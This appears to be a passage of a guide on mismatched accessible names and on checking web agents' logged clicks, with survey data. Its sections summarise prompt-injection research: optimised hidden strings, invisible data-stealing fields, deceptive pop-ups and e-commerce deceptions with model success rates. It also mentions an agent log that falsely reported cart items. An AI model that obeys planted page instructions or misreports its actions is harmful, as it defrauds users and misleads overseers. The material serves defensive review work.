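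The Almanac reports a rise of 4% to 5% in buttons that have an `aria-label` and no corresponding visible label, and calls the trend concerning because people see one thing and assistive technology announces another. This concern is only partly justified, because an icon button without words can't fail Label in Name and might have no name without the attribute. The attribute does harm when it contradicts what the button shows or does, which the Almanac doesn't measure.

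For form inputs, the placeholder row may matter more to a reviewer. A quarter of inputs take their name from the placeholder, the hint inside the field. Some of these fields also have a visible label beside them that has different words and isn't linked to the field. axe-core's rule skips these mismatches, and Davies's 28% probably includes few or none of them.

The Almanac gives two conflicting figures for the share of inputs named only by a placeholder. The higher one, given in its text as 53% on desktop and 55% on mobile, can't be right if 34% of inputs use a `<label>` and 25% have no name, because the desktop shares would add up to 112%. It may have a different denominator, such as pages or only those inputs that have a placeholder. The lower figure is the better one to use because it fits with the shares for other sources of names.

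A count of missing names leaves out names that exist but are of little use to a reviewer. In the Almanac, about 8.5% of the alternative texts on images end in a file extension such as ".jpg". If such an image is the only content of a link, the log shows a click on a link named after a picture file. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, 13.4% of the images with alternative text had questionable or repetitive text, including words like "image" and text identical to that next to the picture.

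The Almanac also reports that about 2% of desktop sites use an accessibility overlay, which could be responsible for a wrong name. Only 0.2% of the thousand most popular sites use one, so a reviewer who finds a wrong name on a popular site should usually look for another cause first.

### Missing names on a million home pages

The WebAIM Million uses WAVE, WebAIM's testing engine, which examines each page after its scripts and styles have run. The 2025 figures in the table come from WebAIM. McSaveney's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026) gives WebAIM's 2026 results for form fields and links, and Boston 25 News' *Black Friday deals are everywhere. Accessible shopping websites?* (2026) gives the 2026 result for buttons. Each figure is the share of home pages with at least one such fault.

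| Fault | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | 51% |
| Link without text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Button without text | 29.6% | 31% |

WebAIM treats a form input as properly labelled if it has a working `<label>`, `aria-label`, `aria-labelledby` or `title`. In 2025, it found that 34.2% of inputs had none of these. Such inputs lack accessible names, except that a field with only a placeholder can still have a name in an agent's log, because WebAIM doesn't count placeholders as labels.

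HTTP Archive counts inputs with no name separately from those with only a placeholder, and each group makes up about 25% of inputs. The combined share, about half, is well above WebAIM's 34.2%. The surveys use different tools, and HTTP Archive includes pages other than home pages, so a gap is not surprising. HTTP Archive's 25% for inputs with no name is the closer measure of how often a log entry will have an empty name.

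All three faults were slightly more common in 2026 than in 2025. Over the same period, the average number of errors of all kinds per page rose from 51 to 56.1, according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026). These increases don't show that mismatches also became more common.

Mismatches have had more opportunities to arise, though, because pages use more ARIA labels, and an `aria-label` on a button with text can go out of date. In 2025, home pages had an average of 25 attributes that set an ARIA label or description, 28% more than a year earlier. McSaveney reports that overall ARIA use rose 27% in 2026.

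WebAIM suggests that AI-assisted coding is probably one reason for the recent trends. McSaveney argues that AI coding tools add accessibility attributes freely, including wrong or unnecessary labels, and that the result can pass a scan and still fail a blind user. These labels are a plausible source of mismatches, but he offers only an observation about AI-generated code, with no count. In 2026, pages with ARIA averaged 59 detected errors, compared with 42 on pages without it. WebAIM cautions that the pages with ARIA were also more complex, so the attributes may not have caused the extra errors.

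### Descriptions in Android apps

Many agents operate phone apps instead of websites. On Android, developers can give an element that shows no text, such as an icon, a short name called a content description. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured how often these descriptions were present in two collections of app screens that researchers use to train and test agents.

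The older collection, Rico, has 66,261 screens from a 2017 crawl of more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, records people carrying out written instructions on a phone and stores the accessibility tree at each step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the 49,822 screens in half of its published files. The two collections together gave them 17,373,614 elements.

The study left most of those elements out of its final calculation. It first removed any that were invisible or had no area. It then counted an element as needing a description if it showed no text and was either an image or something a person could tap or fill in. It excluded embedded web pages and elements that only group others. This left 502,585 elements in Rico and 1,462,544 in AndroidControl.

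In Rico, 17.74% of these elements had a description, compared with 57.27% in AndroidControl. The table covers the main types of element and tappable graphics without text, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call "icon-like" and consider the clearest cases where a description is needed.

| Elements that need a description | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
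| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Inputs | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Icon-like | 33.20% | 62.75% |

These figures measure missing descriptions, so they can't be used to find mismatches. If an app's button reads "Cancel plan" but has the description "Pause plan", the rule excludes it from the calculation because it shows text.

Inputs, which here include text fields, checkboxes and switches, have the lowest coverage in both collections. Android's screen reader can also take a field's name from its hint text, but counting hints as names raises coverage in AndroidControl only from 27.21% to 30.99%. Rico didn't record hints, so the same correction isn't possible there. A screen reader can also use a linked label or the text of inner elements, so some of the remaining inputs do have names.

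Decorative images also make coverage look worse than it is. The accessibility tree doesn't distinguish a decorative picture from a meaningful one, so the rule counts both as needing a description. To test the rule, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich each classified the same 300 elements by hand. They agreed on 93.3%, and more than half of their disagreements were about whether an element needed a description. They therefore treat their coverage figures as lower bounds.

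#### Filler descriptions

The study counted a description as useless filler if it named only the type of element (such as "button"), repeated the element's internal identifier, or consisted of a single character or a number. Filler made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% of those in AndroidControl.

If filler counts as missing, coverage drops to 15.92% in Rico and 56.15% in AndroidControl, which slightly widens the gap between them. The gap therefore isn't due to developers typing meaningless words into the newer apps.

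The filler test recognises only a few patterns. A delete button with the description "Archive" would pass because "Archive" is a normal word. The 1.95% doesn't include this kind of error, which is the most likely to mislead a reviewer.

#### Why the gap isn't a trend

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reject the conclusion that Android developers became three times as diligent between 2017 and 2024, because the collections differ in more than their dates. Rico came from a broad crawl of free apps. AndroidControl covers 833 apps chosen because they suited task demonstrations, and such apps are probably better maintained than average. The collections also differ in how their screens were captured and in which versions of Android they used.

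The study tested whether the gap depended on its own methods. Rico records more technical detail about each element, but using that detail raised its coverage only to 19.36%. The gap stayed between about 30 and 40 percentage points across versions of the rule, and between about 38 and 41 points when the researchers repeatedly sampled whole apps at random. These tests suggest the gap is not a product of the coding rules or of a few unusual apps, but they can't separate the effect of time from the effect of choosing different apps. Measuring change would require following the same apps over several years. The paper cites an earlier study by Fok and colleagues that did this for missing labels.

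A reviewer needs to judge which collection an agent's apps resemble. Popular, well-maintained apps are probably closer to AndroidControl. A good app store rating doesn't help with this judgment, since coverage in Rico was 19.38% for apps rated below 3.5 and 17.61% for those rated above 4.5.

#### The elements that people tapped

A reviewer sees only the elements that an agent used, which may have better or worse names than the rest of the screen. AndroidControl offers some evidence on this, although its demonstrations come from people rather than agents. It stores taps as coordinates, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to find the element under each one. For 43.71% of the taps they matched, that element wasn't clickable, so they used the nearest clickable element that contained it.

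They then compared 26,205 tapped elements with about 3.6 million others on the same screens. Among icon-like elements, 69.96% of the tapped ones had descriptions, 9 percentage points more than the rest. About 5.5 of those points arose because people tapped more often on screens with better descriptions overall, and the other 3.5 because tapped icons had descriptions more often than other icons on the same screen. When the researchers left out taps they had assigned to a containing element, the difference was still 7.4 points.

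Among clickable elements in general, tapped elements were only 3.3 points ahead of untapped ones. Among all elements that needed a description, tapped elements were 2.7 points behind, but this comparison is less informative because most of the untapped elements were pictures that nobody could tap.

So a log of taps on icons may have somewhat fewer missing names than a scan of the same screens. Even so, about 30% of the icons that people tapped had no description. An agent that reads only the tree can't recognise an icon by sight, so it might choose elements with descriptions even more often than people do. The study has no agent runs to test this.

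### A working range for one control

A reviewer can estimate how often names are missing on the web from the measured rates of about one button in ten and one form input in four. For mismatches, the only starting point here is Davies's figure of 28% of pages, and converting it to a rate per control takes some guesswork.

If every page had the same number of controls, the share with a mismatch would be:

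rate per control = 0.28 × (mismatches on an affected page ÷ controls on a page)

Davies's published figures don't include either number in the brackets, so the table tries several values.

| Mismatches on each affected page | 50 controls per page | 100 controls per page | 200 controls per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because a reused component can repeat the same mismatch for every product in a list. If each affected page had ten mismatches, the average across all scanned pages would be 2.8. Even ten is possible, since Davies found an average of 21 accessibility issues of all kinds per page.

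The rate could be higher still if mismatched buttons cluster the way buttons with no name do. Buttons with no name were on about 30% of home pages in WebAIM's 2025 survey and made up about 10% of all buttons in HTTP Archive's. With the same clustering, mismatched buttons could also make up close to 10%. But only 28% to 29% of buttons take their name from `aria-label`, so about a third of those names would have to differ from the visible text. That seems high, since many of those buttons are likely to be icons with no text.

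A reviewer could reasonably assume that between 0.3% and 10% of controls on a web page have a mismatch. That range is too wide to tell whether a session log is likely to contain one. If an agent clicks 40 different controls and mismatches occur at random, the chance that the log contains at least one is about 11% at the low end of the range and about 99% at the high end.

The range includes harmless mismatches and leaves out misleading added words, so it also isn't an estimate of how many log entries would mislead a reviewer. None of these surveys compared the meaning of a name with what the control did.

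Because sites reuse components, mismatch rates can vary widely between them, and a site may have no mismatches or dozens of copies of the same one. If a reviewer can run a mismatch check on the site or on the session's snapshots, the result is better evidence than the range.

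## Names written to deceive

A deceptive name is an accessible name that someone writes so that software reads something different from what a person sees. Suppose a shop's checkout has a button that adds a $9-a-month warranty. The button's visible text is "Add warranty", but its `aria-label` is "Continue". An agent that reads only the accessibility tree clicks it to continue with the order, and the log records a click on "Continue".

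Besides making the sale, the shop can answer a complaint with a screenshot of a clearly labelled button, because the page looks normal to anyone who checks it by eye. A reviewer who reads the agent's log finds no click on a warranty and may look for the cause elsewhere.

The markup doesn't show whether the owner meant to deceive. "Continue" could also be left over from an older version of the checkout, like "Pause plan" on the account page.

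### False names, hidden instructions and invisible fields

A false name misleads the agent about what a control is. Hidden instructions tell the agent what to do, an attack called indirect prompt injection. This attack works because a model receives the user's request and the page's text together, and may follow a command in the page as if it came from the user. An invisible control, such as a fully transparent text field, is one that people can't see but an agent can use.

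| Deception | On the screen | In the tree | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name | Button "Add warranty" | Button "Continue" | A click on "Continue" |
| Hidden instructions | An ordinary picture | An image whose alternative text tells agents to click a nearby link | A click on the link, under its usual name |
| Invisible field | Nothing | Text field "Card number" | A card number typed into "Card number" |

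An attacker can combine these, for example by putting an instruction in the name of an invisible field. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on phishing-style attacks against web agents, lists the accessibility tree, page text and HTML among the places where attackers put instructions. It treats attacks through pop-ups, banners and other visible content as a separate group.

The experiments below test hidden instructions, invisible fields and visible tricks. None tests the warranty button, a visible, working control whose only problem is its name.

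### Hidden text in the tree

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked an agent that received each page as an accessibility tree and ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Their paper, *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, appeared at a conference as *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

The attacker adds a string of text to the page. A search program finds the string by changing it again and again, keeping changes that make the model more likely to answer with the attacker's chosen action. To find one string that works for many requests, the program minimises this sum over 25 prompts, each with a different request:

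loss = − Σ log p(chosen action | prompt containing the string)

Johnson and colleagues did this for pages from five real websites and tested each string on 200 other requests. The chosen actions included clicking an advertisement on a tour company's page and closing the Google Translate tab. On every site, the agent took the attacker's action for at least 83% of the requests.

They also looked for a string that would make the agent send a user's login details to an outsider. They developed it on copies of eight login pages and tried it on eleven others. The agent gave away both the username and the password on three of the eleven, and at least one of them on six.

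These attacks relied on hidden text, and the controls kept their ordinary names. The agent clicked the advertisement by its number in the tree, so a log would record the click accurately but not the reason for it. A reviewer could find the reason in the snapshot, if it covered that part of the page. Johnson and colleagues suggest transparent lettering, which stays in the tree, as one way to hide the text.

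The attack strings failed in tests on two other small models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They also failed more often when the request had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo.

A newer test found that models rarely follow ordinary hidden instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 instructions found on real sites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models followed the instructions in 1.1% of runs with Playwright snapshots and 3.9% with plain text, which doesn't show where on the page the words came from. This doesn't show that the newer models would resist Johnson's strings, because nobody had tuned the real instructions to a particular model, and the models only wrote summaries and had no buttons to click.

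### Invisible form fields

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2025) added invisible fields to web pages to steal personal data. They used 177 steps from recorded web tasks in which an agent had to enter something personal, such as an email address or the recipient of a gift card. They put a fully transparent field near the real one, with a sentence assuring the agent that the transparent field was the right place for the data.

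They tested three versions. Two added a new form, one with the sentence in the form's text and the other with it in an `aria-label`. The third copied the real field and put the sentence in the copy's `aria-label`. An attack succeeded if the agent typed the right data into the added field. The table gives each version's average over eight positions on the page, followed by its result in the best position.

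| Model | New form, sentence in text | New form, sentence in `aria-label` | Copied field, sentence in `aria-label` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 45% (best 67%) | 44% (best 58%) | 38% (best 70%) |
| LLaVA, 72 billion parameters | 35% (best 49%) | 22% (best 41%) | 18% (best 43%) |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 11% (best 16%) | 6% (best 8%) | 5% (best 9%) |

All three are old models, and the smallest completed only 10% of the steps even without an attack. Against GPT-4V, the attack worked almost equally well on average whether the sentence was in the new form's text or its `aria-label`. An ARIA label can therefore carry such an attack but isn't necessary for it. Every added field in this comparison came with a sentence, so the results don't show how many agents would have used an invisible field with an ordinary name like "Email".

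The agent first chose its next action from a screenshot alone, and only then used the page's HTML to find the right element. Attempts to obtain the user's whole request, rather than one detail, failed every time because the screenshot looked normal and the agent never planned to type the request anywhere. When Liao and colleagues made the added text faintly visible, the agent leaked the full request in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V, but still never with the LLaVA models.

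An attack like this also removes evidence. After the agent stopped typing, a script sent the data to the attacker and deleted the field. The agent then usually continued its task. A copy of the page saved at the end of the session would not contain the field, but a snapshot taken just before the agent typed could.

VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged none of the altered pages, and warnings in the agent's instructions made almost no difference. An agent's builder could discard all transparent elements, but many legitimate ones start out transparent and fade in. Ignoring ARIA labels would stop some attacks but would also remove names the agent needs. Liao and colleagues don't offer a filter that avoids both problems.

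### Visible pop-ups and altered carts

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, used deceptive pop-ups that people could see. The pop-ups contained a short version of the user's request, an instruction to click and a banner that read "OK". For agents that also read the accessibility tree, the pop-ups' alternative text repeated the request and the instruction.

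They tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of test websites. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared.

To see how much the alternative text contributed, the researchers emptied it and left the picture unchanged. Clicks on the pop-up fell from 91.8% to 68.1% of steps with GPT-4-Turbo on OSWorld, and from 62.1% to 42.9% with GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The name increased clicks, but the visible pop-up was enough for most of them. Agents that had only a screenshot clicked the pop-up in 80% to 100% of steps.

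Comparing names with labels would help little against such a pop-up, because its name largely matches the picture and both are misleading.

The 86% rate is also for an attacker who knows what the user asked for. When a model had to guess the request from the screen, the rate on VisualWebArena fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. On OSWorld it was still 34.4% for agents with the accessibility tree and 53.9% for those without it.

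Some newer models ignore pop-ups but miss less obvious changes to a page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents WebDecept, a program that adds deceptive features to a test shop. Agents given a screenshot and the accessibility tree each attempted 45 purchases under seven kinds of deception. They had either a brief warning that websites may be untrustworthy or detailed safety rules. Of the runs that reached the deception, the table shows the share that included an unsafe action, first with the warning and then with the rules.

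| Model | Pop-up | Pop-up written for the user's task | Changed link | Item added to cart | Total raised by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 11% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62%, 41% | 100%, 89% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 27% | 100%, 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58%, 21% | 84%, 26% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 19% | 100%, 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100%, 34% | 100%, 49% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 26% | 100%, 83% |
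| GPT-4o (2024) | 53%, 6% | 83%, 6% | 100%, 84% | 100%, 14% | 100%, 88% |

GPT-5.1 almost never clicked a pop-up, but it paid the inflated total every time. The first four models in the table are from 2025, so they aren't the latest either.

The deceptions in WebDecept worked mainly through the visible page, where the pop-ups, added items and false totals all appear. Shi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 with the safety rules but without the tree, and its rate of unsafe actions hardly changed. It still avoided every pop-up and accepted every inflated total. The tree did help it finish tasks. With pop-ups present, it completed 44% of tasks with the tree and 21% with only a screenshot.

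The changed link is the exception because the tree held evidence of the deception. WebDecept altered where a link led, which an agent could find in the tree but a person could not see in a screenshot. The agents still followed the link in 84% to 100% of cases. A log with only roles and names would omit the link's new address, so the click would look correct to a reviewer.

### Limiting an action by what the element is

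One answer to these attacks is to train models to resist them. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, instead proposes INTACT, a system that assumes the model can be fooled and limits the model's actions accordingly.

INTACT first records which party's script created or changed each element, and what the element can do under the rules of HTML and ARIA. For example, a link can open a page, but a heading outside a link or button does nothing when clicked. INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, and the model decides whether the task needs it. Ordinary code carries out the decision on that element only, and only if the element supports the action. If the element comes from a third party, such as an advertiser, the code prompts the user before acting.

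Suppose an advertiser writes a note on a page telling the agent to click "Cancel plan". A normal agent reads the whole page at once, so the note can affect what it does with the button. INTACT gives the model only the note, and the model can only propose an action on the note, which has nothing to click.

Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real web pages, with one attack inserted in each. He told the model to follow any instructions it found on the page, so the test measures the system's protection and not the model's resistance. A conventional planner, which saw the whole page, followed the attack on 73.1% of pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through the planner, and none of those could do more than trigger a request for the user's consent.

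Most of the attacks that got through used the attacker's own controls. In 101 of these 140 cases, the planner chose to click the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step in a form. INTACT can't detect a false but plausible name from a single element. It did prevent data theft. In 546 attacks that asked the agent to copy text from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's field, the planner never copied the text because it had no access to it while processing the field.

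INTACT would not stop the shop with the warranty button, because it assumes that the site's owner is honest and allows a click on any button, whatever its name. It records that the click could send a request, but leaves it to some other safeguard to determine whether that request is a purchase. An element's ARIA role can also make INTACT allow a click it would otherwise refuse.

A third party's script could put the false name on the button instead. INTACT should then ask the user, because it treats any element that such a script has changed as untrusted. On 65.8% of the 1,270 pages in a wider scan, third-party scripts had changed the attributes, text, click responses or other properties of the site's own elements. Iqbal doesn't report how many of these changes affected names. Asking the user helps only if the request shows what the button really does, because a prompt such as "Click Continue?"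 would just repeat the false name.

The results come from single-page plans that INTACT never carried out. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, although Iqbal estimates that running model calls in parallel would cut its time to 12.5 seconds. A model acting as judge found only the conventional plan suitable on 3.7% of tasks. That figure is uncertain because the judge was the same model that had made the plans and couldn't decide about a third of them.

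### What is known about live sites

The 70% in the study of invisible fields is the success rate after the researchers had put a field on the page. Like the other success rates in these experiments, it is not a rate of occurrence, and it does not measure how many sites have such fields.

There seems to be no published count of deceptive names on live sites. The nearest evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who looked for hidden instructions in 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web crawl. They searched for phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, and similar wording, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Other searches brought the total to about 15,400 instructions.

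Few of these instructions would reach an agent that reads only the accessibility tree. About 70% were in places the tree mostly leaves out, such as comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with a page. Some were in attributes, including the `alt` text that names an image. The researchers list 50 instructions carried by links, whose text normally becomes their name, and only one carried by an image.

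The search would not find the warranty button, because "Continue" isn't an instruction to a model. It would miss unusual wording, most other languages and pages behind a login. A site can also show an agent a different page from the one it shows a crawler. Eight in a million is therefore a minimum for one kind of deception, and it does not measure how common false names are.

Site owners had added most of the instructions. Many wanted to disrupt automated visitors or protect their content, and some had set traps to identify bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. An odd word in an agent's form entry may be the result of such a trap, which the owner could have set for a legitimate reason.

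### Names written to attract agents

Site owners also have a reason to write names for agents. Agents such as the one in OpenAI's Atlas browser use ARIA labels, so giving controls clear names helps them use the site correctly, as well as helping people with screen readers. But owners who write names for agents may be tempted to use them for advertising.

Consider a hotel site with a button that reads "Book". The owner could give it any of these names:

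- "Book room 12" tells an agent which room the button is for.
- "Book with free cancellation" is useful if it's true, although the offer should also be on the screen.
- "Book, the best choice for your user" is an advertisement addressed to the agent.
- "See more details" is false if a click makes the booking.

The first three names pass Label in Name because they contain the word "Book", so that test doesn't distinguish them. Another test is whether a name would help someone who hears it from a screen reader. By that standard, the first name is good and the third is a nuisance, even if the owner doesn't consider it deceptive.

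Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions for AI systems to promote content or products, on sites run from 35 hosts. These were mostly attempts to influence AI search and summaries, not names on buttons. No one has tested whether a flattering button name would win bookings from agents. In WebDecept, most of the models clicked a pop-up more often when its message matched the user's task, so a button name that matches a common request might have some effect.

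Even a mild case can mislead a reviewer. If the log records a click on "Book with free cancellation", the agent seems to have chosen a safe option for its user. But those words may exist only in the button's accessible name. If the hotel then refuses a refund, a screenshot will show that the page never visibly offered free cancellation.

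## Checking a recorded action when the name may be wrong

To judge a logged click, a reviewer needs to know what the agent read, what the control looked like and what the click did. On an account page, for example, the agent might read "Pause plan" for a button that visibly says "Cancel plan", and the click might cancel the subscription. Each of these facts comes from a different part of the session record. A long session has too many clicks for a reviewer to look up all three for each one, so the reviewer first selects which clicks to check.

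### Choose the actions that matter

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that five kinds of action need an explicit oversight rule: moving money, deleting something, handling passwords and other credentials, changing permissions, and sending messages to outsiders. A reviewer should add giving consent, such as accepting terms, and accessing private information to this list. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, treats access to private information as a separate kind of consequence.

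The accessible name is a poor guide for this selection because it may be wrong. "Pause plan" sounds reversible, and "Continue" sounds inconsequential. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 70.1% of survey respondents paid closer attention to an agent when the work was important or risky. That habit fails when a wrong name makes a risky click look safe. The type of action doesn't help either because, as Seip and colleagues point out, a click's effect depends on the element under the cursor.

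Network traffic is a better filter. A browser normally uses a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to send data, such as a completed form. A reviewer can keep every click that triggered a POST request to the site, except requests that only report usage statistics. Opening a private message may need only a GET request, so the reviewer should also keep clicks that led to pages with private information. If the record has no network traffic, the reviewer can look for changes on the page, such as a new total or a confirmation message.

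Whether an action is a violation can depend on what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then sends to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the file name is ordinary, and a button named "Send report" would be accurate. A reviewer can recognise the violation only by reading the user's instructions and tracing where the file came from.

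### Establish what the agent read

The best evidence is the exact input the model received before the click. If the record doesn't include it, the form of the action is a clue. An element's identifier, as in `click [1582]`, suggests the agent read text, and screen coordinates suggest it worked from pixels. This isn't proof, because some agents plan from a screenshot and then pick the element from text.

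If an agent had only a screenshot, it never saw the accessible name recorded in the log, so the name isn't evidence of what the agent meant to do. If the agent received both a screenshot and an accessibility-tree snapshot, the reviewer should assume it had access to both the visible label and the accessible name.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, especially if it came after the action. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, asked OpenAI's Operator agent for its reasons at the end of each task because Operator didn't show them by default. Such an answer may be a plausible reconstruction. A sentence the model wrote just before the click, such as "I'll use the Pause plan button", is more useful because it contains the wording the model was working with.

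If the record doesn't show what the agent read, the reviewer can still find out what the click did, but can't assign blame.

### Recover the visible label

The reviewer should open the last screenshot from before the click, find the control and write down its visible label before looking at the logged name. Someone who has just read "Pause plan" in the log may skim the screenshot and think they see the same words there.

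The screenshot has to show the page as it was at the moment of the click. If the page scrolled or a pop-up opened between the screenshot and the click, the recorded coordinates will point to the wrong control. The reviewer should also note any warning next to the button, such as "no refund", because a screenshot agent could see that text.

If there is no screenshot, the reviewer may still find the visible label after the colon in a snapshot, or in a copy of the page saved with its styles. A label taken from HTML without its styles is only probable, because the style sheet could have hidden or replaced it. If no source gives the label, the reviewer should record it as unknown and go on to check the action's effect.

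*CUADebug* (2026) describes a workspace that makes this comparison quick. Six trained researchers used it to trace why computer-use agents had failed. For each step, it showed the screenshot, a marker where the agent clicked, the action's code, the accessibility tree's text and the agent's reasoning together. The researchers relied on evidence such as a mismatch between what the agent intended and what the screen showed afterwards, and they also had to specify what the agent should have done instead.

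### Compare the two wordings

The reviewer needs to ask whether someone who believed the accessible name would expect the same result as someone who read the visible label, rather than use Label in Name as the test.

| Difference | Example (label, then name) | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only capitals and punctuation | "Cancel plan…", "cancel plan" | Check the effect |
| Other words, same promise | "End plan", "Cancel plan" | Note both wordings and check the effect |
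| Added words | "Cancel plan", "Cancel plan change" | Check whether the added words are true |
| A different promise | "Cancel plan", "Pause plan" | Check the effect, then find the cause |
| Name or label unknown | A picture, no name | Rely on the effect |

Even when the wordings match, the reviewer has to check the effect of a consequential click, because both can be wrong.

Borderline cases benefit from a second opinion. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) had three people independently judge whether each of 2,264 agent actions fitted the user's task and, if not, which of three kinds of misalignment it showed. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.84, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They judged actions, not button names, but the result suggests that people can reach consistent verdicts on single steps.

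### Find out what the click did

The quickest way to check what a click did is usually to look at the request that followed it. An address such as `/plan/cancel` suggests a cancellation, although developers can leave an outdated address in place, just as they can an outdated name.

The data sent with the request can be more informative than the address. Suppose the account page's form contains this field:

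`<input type="hidden" name="action" value="cancel">`

Iqbal notes that the browser submits a hidden input with the form even though the input is absent from the accessibility tree. The input isn't on the screen either, so neither a snapshot nor a screenshot could show that this button cancels the plan. The request does show it, because it contains `action=cancel`.

A request proves only that the browser sent it. The server may have rejected it, and even a response with the success code 200 can contain an error such as "Payment failed". The reviewer should therefore look for the result in a later page, such as an account page that lists the plan as ended, or in a confirmation email. If several clicks came before that page, the times of the requests can show which click caused the change.

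A reviewer without any of this evidence may want to repeat the click. They should do so on a test account, since another click on the user's account could cancel, buy or delete something else.

### Decide what caused it

Three causes are possible, and more than one can apply to the same click:

- **Agent error:** the agent had an adequate description of the control and still acted against the user's instructions.
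- **Site fault:** the page gave the agent a wrong description, and nothing suggests that anyone intended this.
- **Deception:** there is evidence that someone wrote the description to mislead.

*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) divides agents' errors into perception, grounding and reasoning. On the account page, misreading the button would be a perception error, clicking the button next to it a grounding error, and deciding to cancel when the user wanted a pause a reasoning error. The study found that changing an interface changes the proportion of each type. A confusing page can therefore contribute to a mistake even when its names are correct, and a report that blames the agent should mention that possibility.

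Site faults and deception are harder to tell apart, because a page's appearance doesn't show who wrote a control. *SusBench* (2025) added deceptive features to websites, and 25 of the 29 people who used them believed the features came from the sites themselves. In Iqbal's tests, the browser's standard attribution also wrongly credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. A false name that looks like the site owner's work may therefore have come from an advertiser's script.

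Old copies of the page are the most useful evidence. If an archived version shows "Pause plan" as the button's visible label, the accessible name is probably left over from that version. If the false name and the new label appeared in the same update, and the confusion earns the owner money, deception is more likely. Without the page's history, "deception suspected" is usually the strongest verdict the evidence supports.

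The reviewer should also check what happened after the click. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), people who labelled failed agent runs marked the step that caused the failure separately from the step where it first became visible. On the account page, the click causes the failure, which becomes visible on the next page, which reads "Your plan has ended". The wrong name can excuse the click, but an agent that receives this next page and still reports that it paused the plan has made a separate error.

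### The same click with two verdicts

Suppose a user asks an agent to pause a subscription until June. The log contains `clicked button "Pause plan"`, but a screenshot from just before the click shows the words "Cancel plan". The click triggered a POST request with `action=cancel`, and the next page reads "Your plan has ended". An archived copy of the page from last year shows the words "Pause plan" instead.

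An agent working from the accessibility tree received only the line `button "Pause plan" [ref=e12]` for the button. It chose the one control that matched the request. This is a site fault, because the owner changed the button but left its old name in the markup.

An agent working from screenshots clicked a button labeled "Cancel plan" although the user wanted a pause, so this is an agent error. The site should still correct the button's old accessible name, but that name did not affect the agent's choice and only made the log misleading.

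| | Agent that read the tree | Agent that read a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Button "Pause plan" | Button "Pause plan" |
| Wording the agent had | Pause plan | Cancel plan |
| Effect | The subscription ended | The subscription ended |
| Cause of the wrong click | Site fault | Agent error |
| Who has to prevent a repeat | The site's owner | The agent's builder |

The user needs the subscription back in both cases, so the remedy shouldn't wait for the verdict on blame.

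If the snapshot line had been `button "Pause plan" [ref=e12]: Cancel plan`, the tree-reading agent would have had both wordings. A careful agent would then have stopped to ask, so the agent would share the blame with the site.

The report should give both wordings and state the effect separately from the cause, so that a reader who disagrees about the blame can still rely on the facts. For the tree-reading agent, it could read: "The agent clicked a button labelled 'Cancel plan', whose accessible name was 'Pause plan'. This ended the subscription. The agent had received only the accessible name."

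### How well people check agents' work

There seems to be no published study in which people reviewed a log with misnamed controls. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case, which arose by accident while people were using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a browser. One participant was ordering pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

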